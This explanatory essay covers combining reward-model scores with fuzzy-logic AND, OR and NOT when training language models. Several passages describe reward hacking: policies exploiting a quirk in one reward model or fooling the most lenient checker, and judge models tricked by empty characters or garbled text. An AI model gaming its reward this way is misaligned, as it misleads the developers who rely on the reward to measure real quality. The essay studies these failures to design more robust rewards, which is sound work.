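No entry in the table is best on every count because of a result from formal logic. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) credits the result to Varnai and Dimarogonas. It shows that no operation T on two numbers can be associative, idempotent, smooth and strictly increasing in both inputs at once. Associativity means that the developer can group requirements in any way. Idempotence means that T(a, a) = a, so listing the same requirement twice has no effect on the reward. Strict increase means that improving any requirement's score raises the reward. The minimum is not strictly increasing, and the product and the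 smooth minimum are not idempotent. The geometric mean is not associative, because averaging A with B and then the result with C gives C half of the total weight.

Flinkow and colleagues give up idempotence. Their logic has two kinds of AND: addition for independent statements and a smooth minimum for statements that share a context. They trained image classifiers with this logic and used formal verification to check whether the classifiers obeyed the constraint. For a rule against confusing clothing with footwear, 97.4% of test cases passed, compared with 31.0% for DL2, an earlier logic designed for deep learning. In this kind of training, the gradient passes through the formula, so learning stops wherever the formula is flat. When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, no gradient passes through the formula, and a flat spot instead gives different responses the same reward.

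There are infinitely many t-norms, but developers with coarse scores, such as a judge model's ratings from 1 to 5, can ignore nearly all of them. *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity* (Bonissone and Decker, 1985) applied nine t-norms to scales of five, nine and thirteen verbal likelihoods, such as "small chance" and "most likely". On the five-level scale, the nine t-norms produced only three different sets of results, represented by the Łukasiewicz t-norm, the product and the minimum. The same three were enough on the nine-level scale if slight differences in about 15% of combinations are acceptable.

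### What each AND assumes about dependence

When the inputs are probabilities, the minimum gives the highest possible probability that both properties hold, the Łukasiewicz t-norm gives the lowest, and the product gives the probability if the properties are independent. Bonissone and Decker use the example of a college where 30% of the students are engineers and 80% are male. At most 30% can be both, and at least 10% must be, because the two groups add up to 110% of the students. The product is 24%, which they call "somewhat arbitrary", since nothing in the question supports independence.

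The same limits apply to any two judgements of a response:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(good on both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

Using the minimum assumes that everyone who approves of the response on its weaker property also approves of it on its stronger one. Using the Łukasiewicz t-norm assumes as little overlap as possible between the people who object to the response on one property and those who object on the other. The product's assumption lies between these two.

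The limits are 0.80 and 0.90 for X, and 0.44 and 0.45 for Y. The lowest possible value for X is well above the highest for Y, so X ranks higher however the properties depend on each other. The choice of AND matters more in the middle of the scale, for example when comparing a response that scores 0.5 on both properties with one that scores 0.35 and 0.95.

| Assumption | Response with 0.5 and 0.5 | Response with 0.35 and 0.95 |
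| --- | --- | --- |
| Objections overlap as little as possible (Łukasiewicz) | 0 | 0.30 |
| Judgements are independent (product) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Objections overlap as much as possible (minimum) | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The minimum favours the balanced response, while the other two favour the uneven one. The minimum is also the most optimistic estimate of the joint probability, although a developer may choose it because it sounds strict.

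A developer can use labelled data to choose between the product and the minimum. If annotators judge the same responses on both properties, the developer can take the responses with a predicted probability of about 0.5 for each property and count how many were approved on both. A share near 25% supports the product, and a share near 50% supports the minimum. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

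The Łukasiewicz t-norm never exceeds the true probability that both criteria hold, which can appeal to a cautious developer, but it is zero whenever a + b is less than 1. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) notes that its slopes vanish on as much as half of the possible inputs. In a test on one small formula with three statements, gradient descent from random starting values still found an optimum about 83.5% of the time, since the slope is large wherever it isn't zero. A nonzero reward is harder to reach with a long checklist, because with n criteria the t-norm is max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)), so twenty criteria must average above 0.95 for the reward to be above zero.

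Not every t-norm corresponds to a possible pattern of dependence. Bonissone and Decker include one that returns 0 unless one of the inputs is exactly 1, so it would give X a value of 0 even though the true probability can't be below 0.80. The limits also don't apply to degrees of goodness, such as rescaled ratings. For those, the choice of t-norm only determines how one property is traded against another.

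### Duplicates, long checklists and zeros

The independence assumption is furthest from the truth when two scores measure the same thing. Suppose a developer adds a second helpfulness model that agrees perfectly with the first. The probability that a response is helpful and harmless hasn't changed, but the product now contains the helpfulness probability twice. The product for Y, which has 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness, drops from 0.45 to 0.20. For a response with these scores swapped, it only drops from 0.45 to 0.44. The two responses used to tie but now differ by a factor of 2.2, even though nobody chose to give helpfulness more weight. This problem is likely with rubrics, since criteria such as "answers the question" and "is relevant" overlap heavily. The minimum is idempotent, so exact duplicates don't change it.

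A long list of criteria causes trouble even without duplicates. If a response has a degree of truth of 0.9 on each of twenty criteria, the product is 0.12. The low product is harmless by itself, because only ratios between responses affect the optimal policy. But a response with 0.99 on nineteen criteria and 0.15 on the last has a slightly higher product, which also rounds to 0.12. Many small doubts therefore lower the product about as much as one near-certain failure, which is the kind of compensation that AND was supposed to prevent. The minimum gives 0.9 to the first response and 0.15 to the second.

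The minimum has the opposite weakness, since it depends on a single score. *Logic Tensor Networks* calls operators that send a gradient to only one input "single-passing". A response can improve on nineteen of twenty criteria and get no extra reward if its lowest score stays the same. GRPO then gives it the same advantage as the responses it improved on.

The generalised mean in *Logic Tensor Networks* has a parameter q that adjusts the score between these extremes. It takes the shortfalls 1 − pᵢ, raises them to the power q, averages them, takes the q-th root and subtracts the result from 1. With q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and Y scores 0.72. Y scores 0.61 with q = 2 and 0.49 with q = 10, which is close to the minimum of 0.45. Every criterion affects the score at any finite q, but the developer has to choose q, and no probability argument determines its value.

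Judging errors also add up. If a judge wrongly fails a good response on 5% of the criteria it checks, and the errors are independent, 95% of flawless responses pass one criterion but only 36% pass all twenty. Even a 1% error rate would reject 18% of flawless responses. But AND makes false acceptances rare. A response that violates one of the twenty criteria passes only if the judge misses that violation, again with a 5% chance, and makes no mistake on the rest, which happens about 2% of the time. Rejecting many good responses to keep out bad ones may suit a safety requirement, but it is wasteful for a long list of style preferences.

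Graded scores don't remove the problem, because the lowest of twenty noisy scores tends to be the one with the most negative error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed and the true scores are equal, the lowest score is on average about 1.9 standard deviations too low.

Finally, a single zero makes every t-norm zero, whatever the other scores are. A developer may want that from a veto, but it also happens by accident. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ByteDance system that arranges products, videos and adverts on a shopping page. The system isn't a language model, but it trains its policy with a GRPO-style method on scores for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. It rescales each type of score within a group so that the worst page gets 0 and the best gets 1. A page that came last on clicks, even by a small margin, would then get a combined reward of zero, so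 the system raises any score below 0.0001 to 0.0001 before multiplying.

*Logic Tensor Networks* uses a smoother floor, replacing a with (1 − ε)a + ε for a small ε. The result is no longer strictly a t-norm, because combining a statement with a certainly true one now raises its value slightly. This hardly matters in practice, and the change made training more stable in the framework's experiments.

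In the log form, the floor ε should be chosen as carefully as a weight, because it sets how much a failed check lowers a response's odds. With γ = 1, a floor of 0.01 divides the odds by 100 for each failure, and a floor of 0.0001 divides them by 10,000. If the checks are all pass/fail, each failure adds log ε, so the reward is the number of failures multiplied by a constant. This is an equal-weight sum, in which passing one check makes up for failing another. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the constant and gives the same advantages as averaging the checks. To keep the AND, the developer has to train on the product itself, which with a floor of 0.01 is 1 for no failures, 0.01 for one and 0.0001 for two. However, responses with one failure and responses with five then get almost the same reward, so the signal is sparse again, as it is with the all-pass reward.

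### Exponents or reference values

A developer may want every property and still care more about some than others. One way to express this is to give each degree of truth an exponent before multiplying:

p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · … · pₙ^wₙ.

In the log form, the exponents become weights on log pᵢ, and the slope on each score becomes wᵢ(1 − pᵢ). *OneTrans-GSR* combines its four scores this way, using experimentally tuned exponents that add up to one.

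These weights are less fragile than weights on raw scores. X beats both Y and its mirror image as long as A's share of the total weight is between 12% and 88%. Some exponents can also be interpreted. Squaring the probability for one property is like requiring the response to pass two independent judgements of that property, just as setting γ = 0.5 does for all properties at once. An exponent such as 1.3 can't be interpreted this way.

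For this reason, Wang and colleagues adjust the reference values instead of weighting the sum of transformed rewards, which they say has no clear motivation or interpretation. If the developer lowers the reference for harmlessness, more responses count as harmless, the reward for harmlessness flattens earlier, and training concentrates on helpfulness. Raising the reference for helpfulness has a similar effect. Either way, the reward still corresponds to something people can check, such as "more helpful than three quarters of the base model's responses and more harmless than half of them".

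Exponents and references behave differently when responses are bad. A developer can double the slope on A for X, from 0.10 to 0.20, either by giving A an exponent of 2 or by raising its reference by 0.81 points. For Y, the exponent gives a slope of 1.10 on A and the higher reference gives 0.73. For a response far below the references on both properties, the exponent keeps A's slope at twice B's, while the higher reference leaves both slopes close to 1. Moving a reference therefore doesn't prioritize one serious failure over another. A developer who needs that priority has to use an exponent, even though its exact value will be hard to justify.

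Wang and colleagues also tuned the reference values they used for combining rewards. They first searched for the best weights in a weighted sum of raw scores. For best-of-k, which draws k responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, equal weights did best, so they set both references at the estimated median of the base model's responses. For reinforcement learning, the best weight on helpfulness was 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. Both settings are lower than the 85th percentile they used for helpfulness alone. They argue that pursuing two goals at once is harder, so the policy is less likely to reach the flat part of the reward too early. They add that their choices are probably not optimal.

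### Several reward models for one property

AND can also protect against errors in the reward models. A developer can train several models of the same property and require a response to score well on all of them. If a response exploits a quirk in one model, the combined reward stays low if the others don't share that quirk.

Here the minimum is the natural choice. The models measure one property, so their verdicts should go together, and the upper limit on the joint probability is closer to the truth than the product. Adding another model that agrees with the rest doesn't change the minimum, whereas a product would count the property once more. Each model still needs its own reference value, or the lowest score may only show which model uses the lowest scale. With models j for each property i, the full reward is

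u = Σᵢ minⱼ log σ(rᵢⱼ − refᵢⱼ),

which takes the worst case within each property and the log-product across them.

Suppose four helpfulness models score a response 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, because it uses a trick that works on three of them. All four score a plainer response 0.72. The response with the trick has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.72, but the plainer response has the higher minimum. If the trick worked on all four models, the response that uses it would have the higher minimum too.

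In the 2023 paper *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues found that optimising the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models reduced overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while real quality falls. In *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble tend to make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues regard ensembles as complementary to their own transformation, which limits the gain from very high scores but doesn't check whether a score is right.

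*OneTrans-GSR* uses a softer version. Its models for clicks, orders and sales value start from different random values and are trained on different batches of data, so that their errors are less alike. For each objective, the system takes the average score and subtracts 0.01 times the standard deviation across models. The result is far from a worst-case score. In the example above, the standard deviation is 0.26, so the penalty would lower the trick's average from 0.750 to 0.747, still ahead of the plainer response. The multiplier would have to exceed about 0.12 to reverse the order. The paper compares the full ensemble method with a single model, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. It also acknowledges that the method doesn't correct a bias shared by every model.

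## Using OR: any one of several properties is enough

OR is the right connective when a response needs only one of several properties. For example, either a correct answer or an honest admission of ignorance may be acceptable. OR is also useful when there is only one property but every test for it is imperfect. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that check a model's answer to a maths problem against an answer key and may reject "180 minutes" because the key has "3 hours". A developer could accept the answer if either the program or a judge model confirms it.

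OR is a poor way to combine requirements. A reward for "helpful OR harmless" would give the maximum score to both a polite refusal and clear instructions for making a weapon.

### Formulas for OR

The standard soft versions of OR are called t-conorms. A t-conorm S meets the same conditions as a t-norm, except that the neutral value is 0 (false) instead of 1 (true), so S(a, 0) = a. Because raising an input never lowers the result, S(a, b) is at least as high as the larger of a and b. Low scores on other properties therefore can't pull a response's combined score below its score on its best property.

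Three t-conorms are common:

- the maximum, max(a, b);
- the probabilistic sum, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is the chance that at least one of two independent statements is true;
- the capped sum, min(1, a + b).

A fourth option is the smooth maximum, (1/k) · log(e^(ka) + e^(kb)), which approaches the maximum as k grows. It isn't a t-conorm, and it can exceed 1. With k = 10, two perfect scores give 1.07.

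The table gives the values and slopes of all four for X (0.90 on both properties) and Y (0.45 on A and 0.99 on B).

| Function | Value for X | Slopes for X (A, B) | Value for Y | Slopes for Y (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 0.90 | tied: a rise in either is enough | 0.99 | 0, 1 |
| Probabilistic sum | 0.9900 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.9945 | 0.01, 0.55 |
| Capped sum | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 |
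| Smooth maximum, k = 10 | 0.97 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.004, 0.996 |

None of them puts X ahead of Y, because OR needs only one success and Y almost certainly succeeds on B. The capped sum ties the two at 1 and has no gradient there, so it can't train the model to improve either response. On a long list, the sum reaches 1 even when every criterion has a low degree of truth. For example, twenty criteria at 0.05 each add up to 1.

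The plain maximum, like the minimum, sends a gradient to only one input. Flinkow and colleagues therefore build the OR in their logic from log-sum-exp, the function also used for the smooth maximum.

If the inputs are probabilities, the maximum is correct when the judgements overlap as much as possible, and the capped sum is correct when they overlap as little as possible. Sometimes the task determines the overlap. A response can't both give the correct answer and decline to give one, so the probability of "correct OR admits ignorance" is exactly a + b, which can exceed 1 only if an estimate is wrong. Two tests of the same property usually agree, so the maximum is a better approximation for them.

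The probabilistic sum also lets many low scores combine into a high one. A response that scores 0.1 on each of ten criteria gets 0.65, which beats a response that scores 0.6 on one criterion and zero on the rest. Listing the same criterion twice raises a score of 0.3 to 0.51. The maximum avoids both problems because it uses only the highest score.

### Why the leading property gets the larger push

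To train on the probabilistic sum as a log-probability, let Q be the probability that the response fails on every property:

Q = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), u = log(1 − Q).

Suppose the score rᵢ rises by a small amount. The sigmoid raises pᵢ by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) times that amount, so 1 − pᵢ shrinks by the fraction pᵢ of it, and Q falls by Q·pᵢ times the amount. The slope of log(1 − Q) adds a factor of 1/(1 − Q). The push on each score is therefore

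Q · pᵢ/(1 − Q).

Only pᵢ differs between properties, so the pushes are proportional to the degrees of truth. For a response with p = (0.1, 0.3), Q is 0.63 and the pushes are about 0.17 and 0.51, so the stronger property gets three times the push of the weaker one. Under AND the pushes would be 0.9 and 0.7, which slightly favours the weaker property.

The same preference appears when training compares two responses. With γ = 1, scoring one point higher on the weaker property multiplies a response's odds by 1.25, while scoring one point higher on the stronger property multiplies them by 1.58. Under AND, the factors would be 2.32 and 1.79. OR therefore favors whichever property is already stronger, and each gain in that property increases its share of the training signal. The signal fades once one property is nearly certain. At p = (0.1, 0.9), the two slopes are only 0.01 and 0.09.

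When all the scores are far below their references, the reward is close to log(e^(r₁ − ref₁) + … + e^(rₙ − refₙ)), which mostly follows the score that is highest relative to its reference. In the earlier example, one response was 6 points below the reference on both properties, and the other was 9 below on A and 3 below on B. AND barely distinguished them, but OR multiplies the odds of the uneven response, relative to the balanced one, by almost ten.

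Under OR, a low reference for one property makes the other properties stop mattering, whereas under AND it makes that property itself stop mattering early. For example, if nearly every response has a degree of truth of 0.9 on A, raising B from 0.1 to 0.9 only lifts the probabilistic sum from 0.91 to 0.99. If the typical value on A is 0.2, the same improvement in B lifts the sum from 0.28 to 0.92.

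### Which kind of answer the policy gives

Wang and colleagues' conditioning argument for AND also works for OR, where the condition is that the response is good in at least one way. This condition determines how often the tuned policy gives each kind of answer.

Suppose 20% of the base model's responses to a prompt have property A, 2% have property B, and none have both. Conditioning on "A OR B" keeps only these 22%, so the tuned policy gives ten A responses for every B response. The strength of the KL penalty doesn't affect this ratio, because A and B responses get the same reward.

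The KL penalty preserves the base model's ratio of A to B. Among all policies that always satisfy "A OR B", the base model conditioned on "A OR B" stays closest to the original, with a KL of about 1.51. A policy that gave A and B equally often would get the same reward, but its KL would be about 2.07. Real training may favour A even more. If GRPO draws eight responses from the base model, there is an 85% chance that none has B, and an update on such a group can't reinforce B directly.

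A developer who wants as many A answers as B answers could tune one policy on A and another on B, then toss a coin to choose which one answers. The OR policy mixes the same two policies with weights of 10/11 and 1/11, which come from how often the base model produces each property.

Work on image generation shows where the two mixtures part. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, combine models that each describe one concept, such as an object's position. An energy-based model gives every image a number E, the energy, and the image's probability is proportional to e^(−E). To get the probability itself, one divides by the partition function Z, the total of e^(−E) over all possible images. For "concept 1 OR concept 2", Du and colleagues start from the sum of the two normalised distributions, which is an equal mixture. Since Z is hard to compute,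 they assume that it is the same for both concepts and add the unnormalised terms:

e^(−E₁) + e^(−E₂).

The logarithm of this sum is again log-sum-exp. Du and colleagues tested the method on computer-rendered scenes, asking for an object at one of two positions. Across 1,000 images, a classifier found the object at the first position in 43.2% and at the second in 41.3%. The assumption about Z seems to have been reasonable for these models, whose energies had similar distributions, partly because of how Du and colleagues normalised the networks.

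It fails in the language-model example. With γ = 1, the unnormalised weight of a response is its base-model probability times its probability of having the property. The partition function is then the share of base-model responses with that property, which is 0.20 for A and 0.02 for B. Adding the weights directly gives the OR policy, with a ten-to-one ratio of A to B. Dividing each weight by its own partition function before adding gives the equal mixture. The even split in the image experiment therefore doesn't show how an OR reward affects a language model.

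The developer can correct the ratio by adding γ · log 10, or about 2.3γ, to the reward of every B response. But the right bonus depends on how often the base model gives A and B responses to each prompt, which the developer would have to estimate by sampling. Asking for a particular ratio is also different from asking for OR, which judges each response separately and is fully satisfied if every response is of type A.

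Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related limit for goals that depend on a policy's average scores. One such goal is to make the lower of two averages as high as possible, which would favour the even split here. A single reward can rank all policies in the same order as such a goal only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of the original rewards. This limit doesn't apply to the bonus, which only has to produce the right optimum for one base model under a KL penalty and doesn't have to rank every other policy correctly.

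Sometimes the base model's ratio leads to roughly the behavior a developer would want, as with "correct OR admits ignorance". On an easy question, the base model might answer correctly 90% of the time and admit ignorance 1% of the time, so the tuned policy would answer correctly about 99% of the time. On a hard question, the base model might answer correctly 2% of the time and admit ignorance 10% of the time, so the tuned policy would admit ignorance about 83% of the time.

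However, a policy that admitted ignorance on every prompt would also earn the full reward. Only the KL penalty discourages this, and developers often keep that penalty weak. Giving an admission of ignorance a degree of truth below 1, such as 0.5, would be safer because a correct answer would then always earn more.

### The most lenient checker

OR reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. If two checkers each accept 5% of bad responses and their errors are independent, combining them with OR accepts 9.75% of bad responses, because 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If each rejects 14% of good responses, the combination rejects only about 2% of good responses.

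The checkers' errors are again probably not independent, since reward models often make similar mistakes, which *Helping or Herding?* links to shared pretraining data. Shared errors bring the false-acceptance rate closer to 5% and the false-rejection rate closer to 14%, so the second checker adds fewer false acceptances but also prevents fewer false rejections. OR is most useful when the checkers wrongly reject different good responses and rarely accept bad ones.

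These rates also describe ordinary responses, and training can make the policy's responses less ordinary. Under OR, the policy can earn a high reward by fooling only the most lenient reward model, and training then makes it use the trick that worked more often.

With graded scores, how easily this happens depends on the formula. Suppose a trick gets 0.95 from one of four reward models and 0.20 from the other three, while an honest response gets 0.72 from all four. Under the maximum, the trick wins, 0.95 to 0.72. Under the probabilistic sum, the honest response wins, 0.994 to 0.974, because four moderate scores outweigh one high score. The trick would need about 0.988 from its one model to tie. Pass/fail checks don't offer this protection, because one pass earns the same reward as four.

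### Rule first, judge second

The most practical use of OR at present is checking answers. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on solutions from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on the hardest of four maths datasets they accepted only 78% of the correct answers. They also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which tend to solve problems whose answers are more complex.

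To address this, they consulted a judge model whenever the rules marked an answer incorrect. An answer earns the reward if either checker accepts it, which is a pass/fail OR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO twice, once with the rules alone and once with the rules plus a small, general-purpose judge. At the best checkpoint of each run, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 55.0% with the rules and 57.3% with both. Training with the judge took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

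A more accurate judge did not help more. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model to check answers. On answers the rules had rejected, this raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but the policy trained with this judge reached only 55.6%. They found that fine-tuned judges could be especially vulnerable to reward hacking. In separate tests, empty characters and garbled text easily fooled every judge that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A rule-based checker would reject such an answer, but under OR a rejected answer still goes to the judge.

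Judges that gave a verdict directly were much more robust, and a training run that used one showed no reward hacking. The choice of judge therefore matters more than judges' accuracy on a fixed test set suggests.

*SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud, 2026), a method for training models that search the web, uses a similar "rule-first, judge-fallback" reward. If the rules confirm an answer, the reward is 1. If they are inconclusive, for example because the answer uses another name for the same person, a judge model gives a score from 0 to 1. If "inconclusive" counts as a rule score of 0, the reward is the maximum of the rule score and the judge score. Checking the rules first saves money because the judge doesn't need to be run on answers the rules accept.

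A fallback is no longer a true OR if the first checker can reject an answer without consulting the second. For example, if a rule-based checker finds "7" where the key has "9", a fallback could return zero immediately, while an OR would still let the judge accept the answer. The two can also differ when scores are graded. Suppose a developer consults a judge only when a reward model's score is between 0.3 and 0.7, and then uses the judge's score instead. If the reward model gives 0.6 and the judge gives 0.2, the fallback returns 0.2, but any t-conorm would return at least 0.6. A fallback can therefore let the second checker overrule the first, which limits the damage if the first is too lenient.

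The reward formula in *SearchArt* doesn't let the rules reject an output outright, so the judge scores every output they don't accept. The team uses an automated auditor to look for unreliable verdicts and reward hacking. They update the auditor as new tricks appear, but keep an update only if the new version passes a set of tests, which include catching at least 95% of a set of hacking cases and wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of clean ones.

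### Training on an OR of different properties

All these checkers test whether an answer is correct. No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on an OR of separate properties, each with its own reward model. The 2024 experiments by Wang and colleagues covered only AND.

The closest substitute for an OR over properties is an OR over the steps of a solution. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, with PPO and a reward model that scored each step of a maths solution. They combined the step scores by taking their average, product, minimum or maximum. The maximum, which acts as the OR, tests whether one decisively good step might be enough to reach the right answer.

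The maximum gave the best result of any method on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but fell below the starting model on the harder MATH benchmark. The minimum, which is closer to requiring every step to be correct, didn't improve accuracy on either benchmark. These results are weak evidence for OR because the runs used different batch sizes, and the run with the maximum also used a lower learning rate for its critic than those with the average and the product. The model was also very poor at maths. When Pan and colleagues trained it on only one of the two datasets, using the product, it solved at most 2.6% of the problems on either benchmark.

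## Using NOT: asking for a property to be absent

Some reward models measure a property that a developer wants less of, such as repetition or toxicity. NOT turns such a score into a degree of truth for the property's absence. This requires flipping the score's sign, and the result depends on whether the flip comes before or after the log-sigmoid transformation.

### Reversing the comparison

Let C be the unwanted property and r the response's score for it. Then p = σ(r − ref) is the probability that people would judge the response to have more of C than the reference does. The degree of truth of "NOT C" is 1 − p, and because the sigmoid is symmetric,

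1 − σ(r − ref) = σ(ref − r).

The right-hand side is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reference has more of C than the response. A developer would get the same probability from a reward model trained on the same comparisons with every label reversed, since reversing the labels changes the sign of both r and ref.

The conditioning argument for "good" also works here. Conditioning the base model on the absence of C multiplies each response's probability by 1 − p, so the reward for training is

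u = log σ(ref − r).

This reward is always below 0 and approaches 0 as C disappears. If r rises slightly, u falls by p times that amount. The reward therefore pushes strongly against C when a response has p = 0.90, and hardly at all when p = 0.01.

### Two substitutes and what they reward

Developers often use the negated raw score, −r, as the reward instead. Another shortcut is to negate the usual transformed reward, log p. The table compares both with the soft NOT. It shows the negated raw score as ref − r, which has the same optimum as −r because ref is constant for a given prompt.

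| r − ref | p | Soft NOT, log σ(ref − r) | Subtracted score, ref − r | Negated transformed reward, −log p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | −4.61 | −4.60 | 0.01 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | −2.30 | −2.20 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| −2.20 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| −4.60 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 4.60 | 4.61 |
| −9.20 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 9.20 | 9.20 |

The subtracted score works well at the top of the table, where C is plainly present, but it keeps rewarding reductions in p however low p already is. With γ = 1, lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies a response's odds by about 10, compared with 1.01 under the soft NOT.

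The negated transformed reward, −log p, has slope −(1 − p), so it pushes hardest on responses that are already free of C and least on those that clearly contain it. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.90 multiplies the odds by 10 under the soft NOT but only by 1.1 under −log p. It also isn't the negation of the statement, because e^u would have to equal the probability that C is absent, and here e^u is 1/p, which is greater than 1.

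Both substitutes also bring back compensation, so a very low repetition score can make up for poor helpfulness. Suppose the goal is "helpful AND NOT repetitive", and every version uses log p for helpfulness. One response scores 2.20 above the reference on helpfulness and 2.20 below it on repetition. The other, a useless fragment, scores 2.20 below the reference on helpfulness and 9.20 below it on repetition. The soft NOT raises the odds of the helpful response relative to the fragment by a factor of about 8. Subtracting the repetition score instead raises the odds of the fragment relative to the helpful response by a factor of about 120, and negating the transformed reward raises them by a factor of about 110.

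### Negation in image generators

Image generation researchers have widely used the second substitute. With γ = 1, training on −log p leads to a policy proportional to π0/p, the base model divided by the probability of the unwanted property. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) combine diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. They multiply by the probability of each wanted concept for AND, and divide by the probability of the unwanted one for NOT.

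Negative prompting, a standard feature of image generators, amounts to the same thing. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking Stable Diffusion for a gentleman "without a mustache", which almost always produces a moustache. Users therefore type "a mustache" into a separate box, and the generator steers away from it. Koulischer and colleagues object that the steering is strongest in images that have nothing to do with moustaches. They add that dividing by p may not give a valid probability distribution, because the result can grow without limit where p is close to zero.

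Their replacement multiplies by 1 − p, as the soft NOT does. The generator then follows the gradient of log p with a factor of −p/(1 − p). Since log p rises at a rate of 1 − p per point of r, the push on the score is −p, the same as in the derivation above. They tested both versions on one-dimensional mixtures of bell curves, where they could calculate p exactly. Multiplying by 1 − p reproduced the target distribution, but dividing by p failed completely. They caution that the failure may be less severe in many dimensions.

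*Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) criticises the new factor for being extremely sensitive to errors when p is close to 1. If p changes from 0.99 to 0.999, the factor jumps from 99 to 999. In a language model's reward, the same change lowers log(1 − p) by 2.3. An error in r does less harm because it changes the reward by no more than the size of the error. A developer with a reward model is therefore better off computing log σ(ref − r) directly from r, which also avoids taking the logarithm of zero when p rounds to 1.

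### Why NOT needs a second condition

"Not dark" could describe a bright image, but Liu and colleagues note that it could also describe random noise. Du and colleagues ran into this problem with their energy-based models, where negating a concept on its own produced "chaotic textures". They therefore paired every negation with a positive concept and raised the divisor to the power 0.01 to keep its influence small.

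Negation had a modest effect in their results on computer-rendered scenes. When they asked only for an object at a given position, a classifier found a particular colour in 20.1% of the images. Adding "NOT that colour" lowered the share to 9.6%, but the share of objects at the right position also fell, from 98.4% to 87.2%. Negation worked much better when it left only one alternative. When they excluded four colours at a given position, the fifth colour appeared 98.2% of the time.

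According to *ContrastiveCFG* (2024), negation can work without a positive condition if the user would be happy with a typical sample that merely lacks the unwanted feature. It needs a positive prompt when the unconditional distribution is too broad to be meaningful, as in text-to-image models. A prompted language model is closer to the first case, because most of what the base model would write is already a fluent attempt at an answer.

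The KL penalty keeps the policy close to that distribution. Suppose γ = 0.1 and a string of random characters has a base-model probability of 10⁻²⁰. The string scores 5 points below the reference on repetition, while ordinary responses score at the reference. Under the soft NOT, the string's odds relative to ordinary responses rise by a factor of about 960, so its probability is only about 10⁻¹⁷. The factor cannot exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024, however low the score. If the developer subtracts the raw score instead, the factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and the optimal policy produces the random string 98% of the time. The penalty protects fluency only if the reward is bounded or the scores stay within a narrow range.

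Even with a bounded reward, the penalty doesn't make the response useful. An empty response isn't repetitive, so if the base model sometimes produces one, rewarding "NOT repetitive" makes empty responses more likely. The developer still has to add "helpful" to the formula.

The penalty also keeps some bad responses in the model's output. With γ = 1, a response with p = 0.90 keeps a tenth of its original weight before rescaling. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once training is close to the optimum, any further cut in the probability of bad outputs lowers the average return (the reward minus the KL penalty). A developer who wants fewer bad responses than remain at the optimum has to weaken the penalty or give the NOT term an exponent above 1.

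### Absence and opposite

The complement of a property is usually broader than its opposite. Suppose a developer wants responses that are NOT formal. The base model answers formally 35% of the time (3 points above the reference formality score), neutrally 60% of the time (1 point below) and in slang 5% of the time (5 points below). With γ = 1, the three rewards produce very different policies.

| Style | Base model | Soft NOT | Subtracted score | Negated transformed reward |
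| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | 35% | 3% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Neutral | 60% | 87% | 18% | 22% |
| Slang | 5% | 10% | 82% | 74% |

The soft NOT removes most of the formal answers and roughly keeps the base model's balance between the other two styles. The substitutes push the model toward the least formal text available. If the developer wants slang, a reward model for slang would express that better than a negation.

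*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug at OpenAI that reversed the sign of the reward while the team was training a model to write text with positive sentiment. Reversing the reward would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled out for the penalty, so it still kept the model close to natural language, but it did not stop the model from pursuing the opposite of the intended goal. The model produced fluent text that the paper calls "maximally bad output".

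The meaning of NOT also depends on the reference value. The developer has to choose a new one when negating a property, because the reference becomes a level to stay below instead of a level to reach. An 85th-percentile reference is demanding for helpfulness but lenient for "NOT repetitive", because 85% of the base model's responses already fall below it. For "NOT repetitive", the 15th percentile would be as demanding as the 85th is for helpfulness. If the reference is far too low, p is close to 1 for every response, and the soft NOT becomes plain subtraction.

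Some repetition is normal in a good answer, so the reference could instead be the score of a response that repeats itself as much as the developer would tolerate. A canned refusal would be a poor reference because it repeats almost nothing, so most full answers would count as repetitive.

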